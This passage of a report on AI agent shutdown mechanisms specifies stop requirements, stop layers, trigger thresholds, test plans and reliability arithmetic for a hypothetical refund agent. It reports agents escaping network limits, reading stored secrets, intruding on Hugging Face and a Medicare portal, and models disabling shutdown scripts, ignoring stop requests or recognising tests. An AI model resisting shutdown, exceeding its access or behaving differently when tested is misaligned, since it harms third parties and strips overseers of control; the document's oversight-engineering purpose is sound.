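A first draft of the requirement might read: "The refund agent can be switched off at any time." Almost any agent would meet it, even if an engineer needed an hour to find the right server. An employee could also claim success after stopping one instance while the other 39 kept issuing refunds. "At any time" could refer to when a person may order the shutdown or how soon the agent must stop. The sentence also omits the queue, the restart and the customers.

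The version below divides the requirement into eight clauses. Next to each is an observation that would fail it.

| Clause | Requirement | Observation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Command | An authorised person shall be able to stop all refunds with one action | The person has to select instances or confirm the order first |
| 2. Scope | The stop shall cover all 40 instances, any later replacements and every refund they have ordered that has not left the retailer's account | A replacement instance orders a refund after the command |
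| 3. Time | With all instances at full load and 200 orders in the queue, no refund shall leave the account more than ten seconds after the command | The payment service's log shows a refund leaving after 11 seconds |
| 4. Unfinished work | The payment service shall hold all remaining orders, and every complaint shall show "paid" or "unpaid" in agreement with its log | A complaint shows "paid", but the log contains no payment |
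| 5. End state | The screen shall show "stopped" only when the payment service has confirmed that the agent cannot order payments and that no refund is still going out; after ten seconds without confirmation, it shall show "unconfirmed" and sound an alarm | The screen shows "stopped" while the connection to the payment service is down |
| 6. Restart | The stop shall survive restarts and updates until an authorised person resets it, and the reset shall neither start the agent nor release held orders | A server restarts, and one instance can order payments again |
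| 7. Memory | The stop shall leave an unalterable copy of the memory and logs, and no instance shall restart from a memory that nobody has approved | A restarted instance reads the old refund policy |
| 8. Fallback | Within one minute of the command, urgent complaints shall reach the refund team and other customers shall receive a message, without using the agent's model | An urgent complaint is still unassigned after two minutes |

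The load in clause 3 is as important as the ten-second limit, because an agent that stops instantly when its queue is empty may take minutes to stop at its busiest.

Someone will probably object to clause 1 because an employee could press the button by accident. ISO 13850 deals with this through the button's placement or a protective cover, and the retailer could similarly keep its button away from everyday controls. Under clause 4, the payment service also keeps the held refunds, so a mistaken stop causes some delay and extra work for staff, but no customer loses money.

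Some of the clauses depend on other companies. If the payment service cannot hold an accepted order, the retailer cannot meet clauses 3 and 4 by improving its agent. It would have to negotiate a hold function, send orders in smaller batches or choose another service. These options are much easier if the retailer writes the requirement before signing the contract.

The ten-second limit is provisional. About 13 more payments would go out in that time at the normal rate, and the retailer must calculate its possible losses to decide whether it can accept this. Clause 3 also measures the time from the command, so an agent that paid false claims for an hour before anyone noticed could pass all eight clauses.

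## Choosing where the stop acts, who may use it and when

The retailer wants one button to stop all refunds, but it has not yet decided what the button will do. The button could send the agent a message, close the programs that run it, cancel its permission to pay, cut its network connection or turn off the servers.

### Five places to act

The table applies each option to the refund agent. A sub-agent is a helper that an agent starts to do part of a job.

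| Where the stop acts | What it stops | What it misses | Does it need the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | New refunds, if all 40 instances read the message and follow it | Queued orders; sub-agents, unless the instance passes the message on | Yes |
| Software that runs the agent | Every instance that this software started | Queued orders; copies and sub-agents running elsewhere; replacements, if the scheduler stays on | No, unless the agent can change the software |
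| Credentials and tool access | New payment orders, whichever program sends them | Queued orders; anything the agent can do with other credentials | No, unless the agent can obtain new credentials |
| Network | Contact with the payment service and other outside systems | Queued orders; activity inside the network; indirect routes out | No, unless the agent finds another route |
| Computing hardware | Everything running on those servers | Queued orders; copies on other servers | No |

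No stop at any of the five places affects orders that the payment service has already accepted, so the retailer needs the hold in clause 4 of its requirement whichever place it chooses.

An instruction to stop is the gentlest method because it lets an instance finish its current case and leave its records in order. But a faulty model may misread the instruction or, as in the reports TC260 cites, disable the shutdown script. An instruction is therefore safe only as the first step of a category 1 stop, in which the agent loses its access after a short fixed delay.

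Withdrawing credentials suits the refund agent best, since the damage comes from its payments. It also stops payments by replacement instances and forgotten copies that use the same credentials. But the payment service has to check the permission for each order. If it checks only at login, an instance that is already logged in can keep paying.

More capable agents can get around this layer. On 5 July 2026, about a week before the main Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, according to its technical report on the incident. It rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service. They never had a direct internet connection, so a network stop that blocked only direct connections would not have blocked this route.

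Turning off the hardware works on any program, but it can erase memory that investigators need. A retailer that rents its servers may have no access to the hardware and would have to ask the cloud company to turn it off.

It is still best to revoke the refund agent's payment permission before closing its instances, shut down the scheduler as well, and keep a network block as a backup. The agent must not have access to the controls for these steps, because it could perhaps use them to reverse the shutdown. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool.

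### What OpenAI had to switch off

OpenAI used nearly all these layers in July. Its staff began stopping the active evaluation runs on 19 July. Early on 20 July they shut down six groups of programs that agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used to exchange messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts. Later that day OpenAI blocked the evaluation from starting, initially denied its research workloads any outbound network access, and cut them off from the shared service.

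By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down, and it had locked away the model weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been used little.

OpenAI owned the models and ran the research environment, yet it needed ten days to find everything. A retailer that promises to stop "all copies" should therefore have a list of them before an emergency, including test versions and backups that can start automatically. OpenAI is now developing a tool that can halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or task.

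### Who may order a stop

| Party | What it can stop | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Access to a model that it hosts, for one customer or for all | It cannot tell which refunds customers are owed |
| Application provider | Its own hosted service, or a faulty feature through an update | It may be unable to reach software on a customer's servers |
| Deployer | The instances it runs, the permissions it granted and its account with the payment service | It usually cannot change the model |
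| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it order a company to stop | It depends on reports and usually has no technical access |

The deployer should normally act first, because it sees the harm and controls the permissions. The application provider should act when the same fault appears at several customers. The model provider should act when the danger comes from the model itself or the deployer does not respond. A regulator is most useful when a company refuses to stop. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is meant for that case, but only for very large systems. The retailer built its own refund agent, so it is both application provider and deployer.

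Within the retailer, many people should be able to stop the agent, but only a few should be able to restart it. The payments manager on shift, the on-call engineer and the head of the refund team could each be allowed to stop it. If only the manager could, stopping it would take longer whenever the manager was away. A restart can wait, so the retailer can require two people to approve it after seeing evidence that the fault is gone.

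### Contracts and misuse

Nikki Bhargava, the technology lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, points out that a customer cannot simply pull the plug on a system that runs on someone else's computers. Large companies don't always know when a vendor has turned on AI functions in software they already use. A company that buys an agent therefore needs its contract to cover at least these points:

- a stop control that the customer can use at any hour without the vendor's agreement
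- a time limit for cancelling work that the vendor's systems have already accepted
- notice before the vendor adds an AI function, changes the model or moves the work to a subcontractor
- an emergency contact on each side who answers at night
- no penalty for a stop that the customer orders in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary

A contract can also say who pays for damage, though Bhargava warns that it is hard to prove whether the model, the customer's data or poor supervision caused the harm. Some US states are unwilling to let a company avoid responsibility by arguing that it did not control the model. In those states, the contract may settle which company pays without protecting either from claims by the person harmed.

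People can misuse the stop to do damage. A dismissed employee could halt 80 refunds a minute out of spite, and a blackmailer with a manager's password could threaten to do the same during the Christmas rush. A vendor could use its own switch to pressure a customer over an unpaid bill, so the contract should allow the vendor to stop the system immediately only for safety or security reasons.

Requiring a second person to confirm each stop would prevent some of this misuse, but every minute spent looking for that person could cost the retailer €2,000. It is better to let one person stop the system and limit misuse in other ways. The retailer can give each authorised person a personal login, have the system record every stop and alert a second manager at once, and cancel people's access on the day they leave.

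### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The developer can take down its own download page, warn users and release a corrected version, but it cannot stop or change the copies that other people already have. It therefore could not comply with a rule ordering it to shut the model down. Only the people running the copies, or the companies renting them servers, can stop those copies. A regulator would first have to find them all, and people who use the model for crime would ignore a request to stop.

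For an individual deployer, though, open weights can make stopping easier. If the retailer ran an open model on its own servers, it would control every layer in the first table, down to the hardware. It would also be safe from a stop ordered elsewhere. A hospital that worries about a US order cutting off its hosted model could keep an open model as a fallback.

Open models can help with defence too. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model from China to help end the July intrusion two days after detecting it.

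### The four parts of stop time

Stop time has four parts. Detection runs from the start of the unwanted behaviour until a person or automatic rule that can order a stop detects it. Decision then runs until that person or rule gives the order. Transmission runs until the order has reached the agent and removed its ability to act. Settling runs until the work already under way has ended.

The table compares a stop by the payments manager with a stop by an automatic limit. The refund agent pays out €2,000 a minute in both cases. All figures are invented.

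| Part | Manager orders the stop | Automatic limit orders the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Decision | 5 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Transmission | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Settling | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Total | 20 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Paid out | €40,000 | €12,000 |

These loss figures include every refund, although customers were owed some of them and the retailer may recover others. A fault that also increased each refund would cost more.

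The agent in this table fails the retailer's requirement that the last refund leave within ten seconds of the command. Meeting this requirement would cut transmission and settling from five minutes to ten seconds and save about €9,700 in either column. The automatic limit saves more, €28,000, because it shortens the time before the command. With both changes, the agent would pay out about €2,300 before it stopped.

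### Where the time went in three incidents

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software installation on 1 August 2012. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, an internal system began sending e-mails about the error at 8:01 a.m. and had sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm then sent millions of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes, losing roughly $10 million a minute.

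Staff did not detect the fault before the market opened, but they spent most of the 45 minutes diagnosing it and deciding what to do. Senior staff noticed a large position building in one account as trading began. They could not quickly tell where it came from, and the monitoring tool neither displayed the account's limit nor raised an alarm. Technicians looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers.

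The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At its average rate of growth, the position would have passed that limit in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but it had no procedure that told staff when to disconnect a faulty system, which the SEC criticised. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

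In the Hugging Face intrusion, detection took up nearly all the time.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Event in OpenAI's timeline |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an evaluation, and on-call responders advise that no stop is needed |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have compromised an internal service |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
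| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face for the first time |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert about activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the evaluation runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

More than eight days passed between the first disclosure of data and the alert of 19 July. The first stops came about five and a half hours after the alert. By then the intrusion had been over for six days, so an instant off-switch would have made no difference to Hugging Face at that point. The alert was not about Hugging Face, and OpenAI made the connection only after investigating further.

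OpenAI made the wrong decision on 27 June when it let the run continue despite having a warning two weeks before the intrusion. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also claims that its expanded monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate already knowing what to look for.

The third case took longer still. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June 2026, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, following a review of past agent runs.

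OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the agency that runs the portal. It e-mailed a public address for security tips on 10 September, and agency staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent had entered it. The agent's access had ended long before, but until the portal went offline, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Information Age quotes OpenAI as finding no evidence of access to patient-level records.

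The agency did not notice the access either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An organisation whose agents can reach other people's systems should therefore know in advance how to contact those people urgently, and should give them a way to report its agents.

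A test that starts with the stop command would have missed the main delay in all three cases, which is a reason to measure detection time separately. Three cases are too few to show how often detection takes longest, especially since problems that staff catch within a minute rarely make the news.

### Setting the trigger

A trigger based on total spending would not catch the fault in the stop-time example, because the faulty agent pays out €2,000 a minute, the same as on a normal day, but to the wrong people. The retailer needs a measure that changes when this happens, such as the number of refunds without a returned parcel in the warehouse's records.

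Suppose about 4 of the 80 refunds each minute normally lack such a record because parcels get lost. If these cases occur independently, the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for random counts, gives the number of false alarms. The table compares two limits for an agent that runs day and night.

| The agent stops if unmatched refunds in one minute exceed | Unnecessary stops | Time to catch a fault that makes all 80 unmatched | Average time to catch a fault that raises the number from 4 to 10 |
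|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 or 3 a week | 1 minute | About 5 minutes |
| 16 | Less than 1 a year | 1 minute | About 37 minutes |

The smaller fault causes 6 wrong refunds a minute, worth €150, so about €5,500 would go out before the higher limit triggered, compared with about €700 for the lower one. But if staff need 15 minutes to check each unnecessary stop, 1,200 refunds fall due in that time, and the refund team can handle only 60. Staff also learn from frequent false alarms to dismiss the next one or switch the trigger off.

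The retailer can use both limits. Above 12, the system alerts the manager and holds only the unmatched refunds. Above 16, it stops everything. This also gives less power to someone who floods the shop with false complaints to provoke a shutdown, since the first response affects only claims like theirs.

Some events, such as the refund agent trying to use a password that nobody gave it, justify a stop the first time they happen because there is no normal rate to compare them with. A stop may be an overreaction if a configuration error caused the attempt, but that error needs fixing before the agent continues.

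When the evidence is unclear, the person on duty has to compare two costs. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs the retailer €1,500 in overtime and compensation, while letting a real fault run during a 15-minute investigation costs €30,000. Stopping first is cheaper on average whenever the chance of a real fault is above 5% (€1,500 / €30,000). The retailer should calculate this threshold beforehand and give it to staff as a rule, so that nobody has to work it out during an alarm.

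The same calculation can justify waiting. With the heart-warning software mentioned earlier, staff should usually take over the monitoring before anyone switches it off. But pausing OpenAI's evaluation on 27 June would have delayed some research and inconvenienced no customers, so it would have been reasonable even on weak evidence.

OpenAI has since changed its default. Under the plan in its technical report, staff receive the most severe alerts at any hour and may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody responds. The retailer could also pause by default, but it would need a shorter time limit, because 30 minutes of faulty refunds would cost it €60,000.

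### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports, from the company's account, that the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

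OpenAI first stopped the affected run. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The broader stop makes sense because the gap was in the network controls, which other runs may also have relied on. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that proved false, the company could not use the same argument to justify continuing similar runs.

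Tool use was the natural way to define the scope of the pause, since a model without tools can produce text but cannot contact other systems by itself. OpenAI said it was defining tool use broadly. Read literally, the pause would also have covered companies that use these models through agents, and those companies would have needed their fallbacks immediately. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the measure only as a halt to training, so its effect on customers is unclear.

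OpenAI planned to end the pause once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done further adversarial testing, rather than on a set date. It has since added two independent controls, either of which would have blocked this route. It will not resume training the model involved. Condon notes that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

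## Testing and auditing the shutdown mechanism

OpenAI expected its training run to stop automatically on 20 September, and learned during the incident that it would not. A test should reveal such a fault earlier, but few of the rules compared above call for one. Catalogues of controls can also omit tests. myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control* describes a control that lets authorised people halt an agent immediately, but specifies neither a stop time nor a test, so a company could claim to meet it with an untested shutdown button.

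Recent American guidance is more demanding. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise operators to test and attack their controls before relying on them, and to have independent outsiders assess them.

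### The test plan

The plan below applies to the retailer's refund agent, whose 40 instances pay out €2,000 a minute. No refund may leave the account more than ten seconds after the stop command. The retailer can run most early tests on a copy of the system connected to a test version of the payment service, so no real money moves.

The plan starts with a design inspection. The inspector traces the route from the button to the payment service and lists everything that can order a refund, including the scheduler, forgotten test copies and every credential the payment service accepts. If the agent can change any part of the stop, the design fails at this stage. The inspector also looks for programs that react to a stop. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that starts a task when an agent's regular signal stops arriving. Stopping the agent would trigger that task,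 so the stop has to disable it first.

Next, the tester tries each stop path separately. The retailer has three: revoking the payment permission, closing the instances together with their scheduler, and blocking the network. If all three are active at once, one working path can hide two broken ones. Each path needs its own pass criterion. The tester also needs separate tests for the payment service's hold on accepted orders, the automatic trigger, and the login of every person who may order a stop.

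The tester then repeats the stop at full load, with 200 orders in the queue. The retailer could also follow the rule for European trading firms and test at twice its highest volume of the past six months. Next, the tester breaks one part at a time, for example by disconnecting the payment service, crashing the control screen or restarting a server halfway through the stop. If the screen shows "stopped" while the payment service is disconnected, the test fails even if all payments have ended.

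The tests so far measure time from the stop command. An unannounced drill measures it from the start of the fault, so it includes the time the people on duty take to notice the fault and decide what to do. The retailer simulates a fault by planting false complaints that lead to refunds into its own accounts, and only the drill leader and the payment service know. Suppose that in a drill on a Tuesday afternoon, the manager orders a stop within a minute. In another at three in the morning, the alarm goes to the phone of an engineer who has left the company, and it takes 22 minutes for anyone to order a stop. In a real fault, the agent would have paid out €44,000 by then.

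Participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If well-trained staff keep missing the time limit in drills, the retailer needs an automatic trigger rather than more training. Staff may mistake a real alarm for part of a drill, so the retailer should tell them to treat every alarm as real until the drill leader ends the exercise. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an incident, is cheaper and avoids this risk, but it doesn't test whether the button works.

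After each stop, someone has to confirm that the effects have stopped. Lu proposes an independent verifier, separate from the software that carried out the stop, which looks for running programs, pending tasks and remaining permissions. The verifier's job is easier than the agent's because it can check whether money has left the account without judging a complaint. It can read the payment service's log and try to order a one-cent refund with the agent's credentials, which the service should refuse. These checks run after the stop, so they do not delay it.

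In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga recommends relying on the log of the system that the agent acted on and treating the agent's own account as only a claim. He cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. The refund agent writes to customers, so the verifier should check outgoing messages as well as payments. It also has to watch for long enough. If the retailer's system sends some orders in a nightly batch, ten minutes without activity in the afternoon is little evidence that the shutdown worked.

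The test includes restoring the service. The tester checks the retailer's clauses on restart and memory, and one instance can then run under observation before the other 39 start. Under the American practices described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should also confirm before a restart that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should check that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

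ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports from the same NIST workshop that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so a replay can mislead. If the retailer gives the agent the old complaints again, the agent may decide them correctly and never set off the alarm. Feeding the recorded refund orders straight into the monitoring system is better.

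The test should also include recovering at least one payment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects, where necessary, to whoever controls the environment where it runs. For the refund agent, that is the retailer, which needs the payment service's help.

Finally, the retailer repeats the tests after every major change, and should decide beforehand which changes count as major. These would include a new model, a new tool or permission, a different payment service, and a peak volume higher than the one tested. The retailer does not always have to repeat every test. For example, a new model does not change the payment service's hold function, so the earlier evidence for that function remains valid. A new night shift needs another drill, even though the software has not changed.

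### What an auditor should see

| Step | Evidence | Sign that the mechanism exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the design | A dated diagram, and a list of credentials that matches the payment service's own list | The diagram shows 40 instances, but the scheduler may start 60 |
| Test each path | A separate result for every path, trigger and login | A single test with all controls active |
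| Add load and faults | Logs that show the load, the queue and the part that failed | Every test took place at night with an empty queue |
| Run drills | The times of the first false refund, the alarm, the order and the last payment | Everyone on duty knew the date, or the only record is the minutes of a meeting |
| Confirm the effects | The payment service's log and the verifier's findings | A screenshot of the word "stopped" |
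| Restore the service | Two approvals, the version of the memory, and the outcome of each held order | The agent was running again before anyone approved it |
| Repeat | A test date later than the last major change | The report names a model that the retailer has since replaced |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) advise auditors to ask for the results of rollback tests and to check that each problem found has a repair plan with timestamps, an owner and proof of completion. They also call for an independent assessment at least once a year. Auditors could ask for similar evidence about a shutdown mechanism. A record of a failed stop, a repair and a successful retest is more convincing than three years of perfect results, because it shows that the tests can detect a fault.

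The auditor should also choose one stop path, decide when to test it, and watch the test. Afterwards she needs the original logs rather than a summary, and has to check that the systems that recorded them had matching clocks. If the payment service's clock runs eight seconds behind the retailer's, a refund sent 11 seconds after the stop command will appear to have been sent three seconds after it.

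### How many successful stops are enough

An earlier example required twenty consecutive successful stops. A mechanism that fails one time in ten would pass that test 12% of the time.

If a mechanism fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that this chance is at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

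If all n trials succeed, the tester can claim at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. This means a mechanism with a failure rate of p or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The last column assumes that each trial on the test system takes two minutes.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Successful stops needed, with no failure | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 14% of the time | 20 | 40 minutes |
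| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 10 hours |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time | 2,995 | 100 hours |

A script can run 299 trials overnight, so most companies can test a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If one trial fails, the retailer cannot leave it out of the results. It can repair the fault and restart the count from zero, because the repaired mechanism is a different one. If it changes nothing, it needs 473 trials in total, with no other failures, to support the 1% claim.

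The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If the script repeats the same stop 299 times in one night, with the same queue and connections, the results provide less evidence than 299 independent trials would. For example, they would not reveal a failure caused by a certificate that expires in March. The tester should vary the load, the time of day, the person who triggers the stop and the state of the queue, and spread the trials over several weeks.

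Drills can't produce such numbers. Twelve monthly drills without a failure support only the claim that the team fails less than 22% of the time. Drills are mainly useful for finding faults such as the outdated phone number.

### Stopping 40 instances, or 1,200

If each instance has to respond to its own stop command, the chance that all of them stop falls as the number of instances grows. If each stops with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the probability that all 40 instances stop is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%, so about one attempt in 25 leaves at least one running. With 1,200 agents, roughly the number in the Hugging Face incident, the probability that all stop is only 30%.

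Making each agent's stop mechanism more reliable is a slow way to solve this problem. For all 1,200 agents to stop in 99% of attempts, each could fail only once in about 119,000 stops, and the tester would need some 358,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate that rate. It makes more sense to act at a point that all the agents share. If the payment service cancels the one permission they all use, the reliability of the shutdown no longer depends on the number of agents.

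A shared stop can fail for every instance at once, however, and even separate stops are rarely independent. Because the retailer's 40 instances are identical, one bad update or expired certificate can disable the stop for all of them. If every failure had such a common cause and occurred once in 1,000 attempts, all 40 instances would stop 99.9% of the time, compared with 96% if failures were independent. But when the stop failed, all 40 would continue to pay out a total of €2,000 a minute. With independent failures, usually only one instance would still be running, paying out €50 a minute.

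Common causes, which can make both paths fail at once, also weaken a backup. Suppose the permission and the network block each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures were independent, they would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a tenth of the failures affect both, they fail together about once in 1,000. Safety engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The retailer can reduce it by giving the two paths different credentials, suppliers and administrators. An agent that can reach the controls of both paths is also a common cause.

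### Proof tests and IEC 61508

A shutdown switch that once worked may have broken without anyone noticing, because the agent runs normally without it. A proof test is a periodic test that reveals such hidden failures so that someone can repair them.

If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per hour and the switch is tested every T hours, the average probability that it is broken when somebody needs it is about λT/2. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two tests, so a switch that fails stays broken for T/2 hours on average before the next test. The approximation holds if λT is small, each test finds every fault and repairs are quick.

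At a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, the switch fails about once in 11 years. If it is tested yearly (every 8,760 hours), the average probability that it fails when needed is still about 0.044, or one in 23. Testing the same switch monthly (every 730 hours) lowers that probability to 0.0037, or one in 274.

IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels by the probability that a safety function fails when needed. In the 2010 edition, these probability bands apply to functions needed no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead.

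| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure when needed | Test interval that would reach it at λ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Yearly (0.044) |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Monthly (0.0037) |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Daily (0.00012) |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Every ten hours (0.00005) |

The retailer could not claim a level on this arithmetic alone, because IEC 61508 also sets requirements for the design and the development process. The arithmetic also assumes that the tests find every fault. Suppose the monthly test uses a short queue and misses the tenth of possible faults that appear only under full load. If the retailer runs a full-load test once every five years, the average failure probability is about 0.025, almost seven times the figure in the table. A full-load test every year reduces it to about 0.008. It is therefore sensible to combine a quick monthly test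 with a thorough yearly one.

The bands suit the switch because it has one job, it clearly passes or fails, and the retailer can count faults such as lapsed permissions and broken connections over the years. The failure rate λ is still less certain than for a relay. IEC 61508 treats software errors as design faults and prescribes development and testing methods for them rather than a failure rate.

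The bands suit a model much less well. A model doesn't wear out between tests, and a repair cannot return it to an "as new" condition. Whether it stops when ordered to depends on the wording, the task and the rest of the conversation, so it has no single failure rate λ. It may also behave differently during a test than in use.

### Whether a model would let people stop it

Theory gives some reason to hope that a suitably designed agent would let a human switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a human. The robot can carry out an action without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but doesn't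 know U.

Suppose a refund agent considers a batch of unusual refunds. It gives them a 90% chance of being worth +10 to the retailer and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. If it waits for a manager who always decides correctly, she allows the good batches and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 9. The incentive to leave the off-switch working is the difference between waiting and the next best option:

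Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)} = min{9, 5} = 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ, the robot's incentive to let the human switch it off, is never negative if the human is rational. Δ is positive if the robot also thinks that good and bad outcomes are both possible, because a stop then gives it useful information about what the human wants.

The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgement. The table shows what happens if the manager wrongly stops a share of good batches and allows the same share of bad ones.

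| The agent's belief about the batch | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect manager | Manager's error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −50 | 4 | 9 | 36% |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% chance of −50 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 5% |

The more certain the agent is, the fewer mistakes a manager has to make before the agent does better by bypassing them. Bypassing can be right, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a car should not give the child an off-switch. But an agent that is wrongly certain would bypass a competent manager by the same reasoning.

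In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) extended the result to any pattern of beliefs and human error, because they considered the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. They found that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops another assumption, that both players can see everything relevant. If the refund agent has read a warehouse record that the manager has not, the agent learns less from a stop about whether the refund is right.

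To base a certificate on this theory, an assessor would have to show that the model aims to serve the retailer, is uncertain enough, and expects the manager to judge well. There is no accepted way to measure these things in a commercial language model, so the assessor can only observe what the model does.

### What tests of model behaviour can show

In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. The UN's scientific panel on AI included such findings in its preliminary report, according to Rudaw. For a buyer, it is more useful to know how often a particular model ignores an ordinary stop request.

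*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for seven models. The researchers inserted a stop request partway through recordings of software agents at work and collected each model's reply. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the authorised operator. The experiment used 50 tasks from each of three collections and tried six wordings of the request at ten positions in each task, for a total of 63,000 replies across the seven models.

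On average, models failed to comply in 0.8% of replies on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' work. Rates varied widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model, failed to comply in 0.9% of replies on the coding tasks and 11.7% on the command-line tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Some models kept working even after confirming the signature, and a common explanation was that the work took priority or was nearly finished.

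In the developers' recordings, four models gave 3,000 replies each and never failed to comply. If those replies were independent, the formula above would put each model's failure rate below 0.1%. But they came from only 50 recordings, and replies within one recording may well resemble each other. In the worst case, each recording counts as a single trial, and with 50 trials the formula only puts the failure rate below 6%. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by treating each recording as a unit when they calculate uncertainty.

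Collecting more replies would not help if a model stops only because it recognises the test. To estimate how recognisable their tests were, Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation.

| Source of the recording | Average score before the stop request | Average score with the stop request |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 0.920 | 0.948 |
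| Command-line tasks | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| Real developers' work | 0.430 | 0.788 |

The judges found the standard tasks easy to recognise as tests. The developers' recordings looked much more natural until the stop request arrived, which suggests that the request itself reveals the test. Still, the score of 0.788 is slightly below the 0.807 the judges gave a reference set of genuine transcripts. The retailer could use this approach with its own past complaints. However, the scores reflect only the opinions of two outside judges, and a tested model might notice other clues.

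### Where standards should put the requirement

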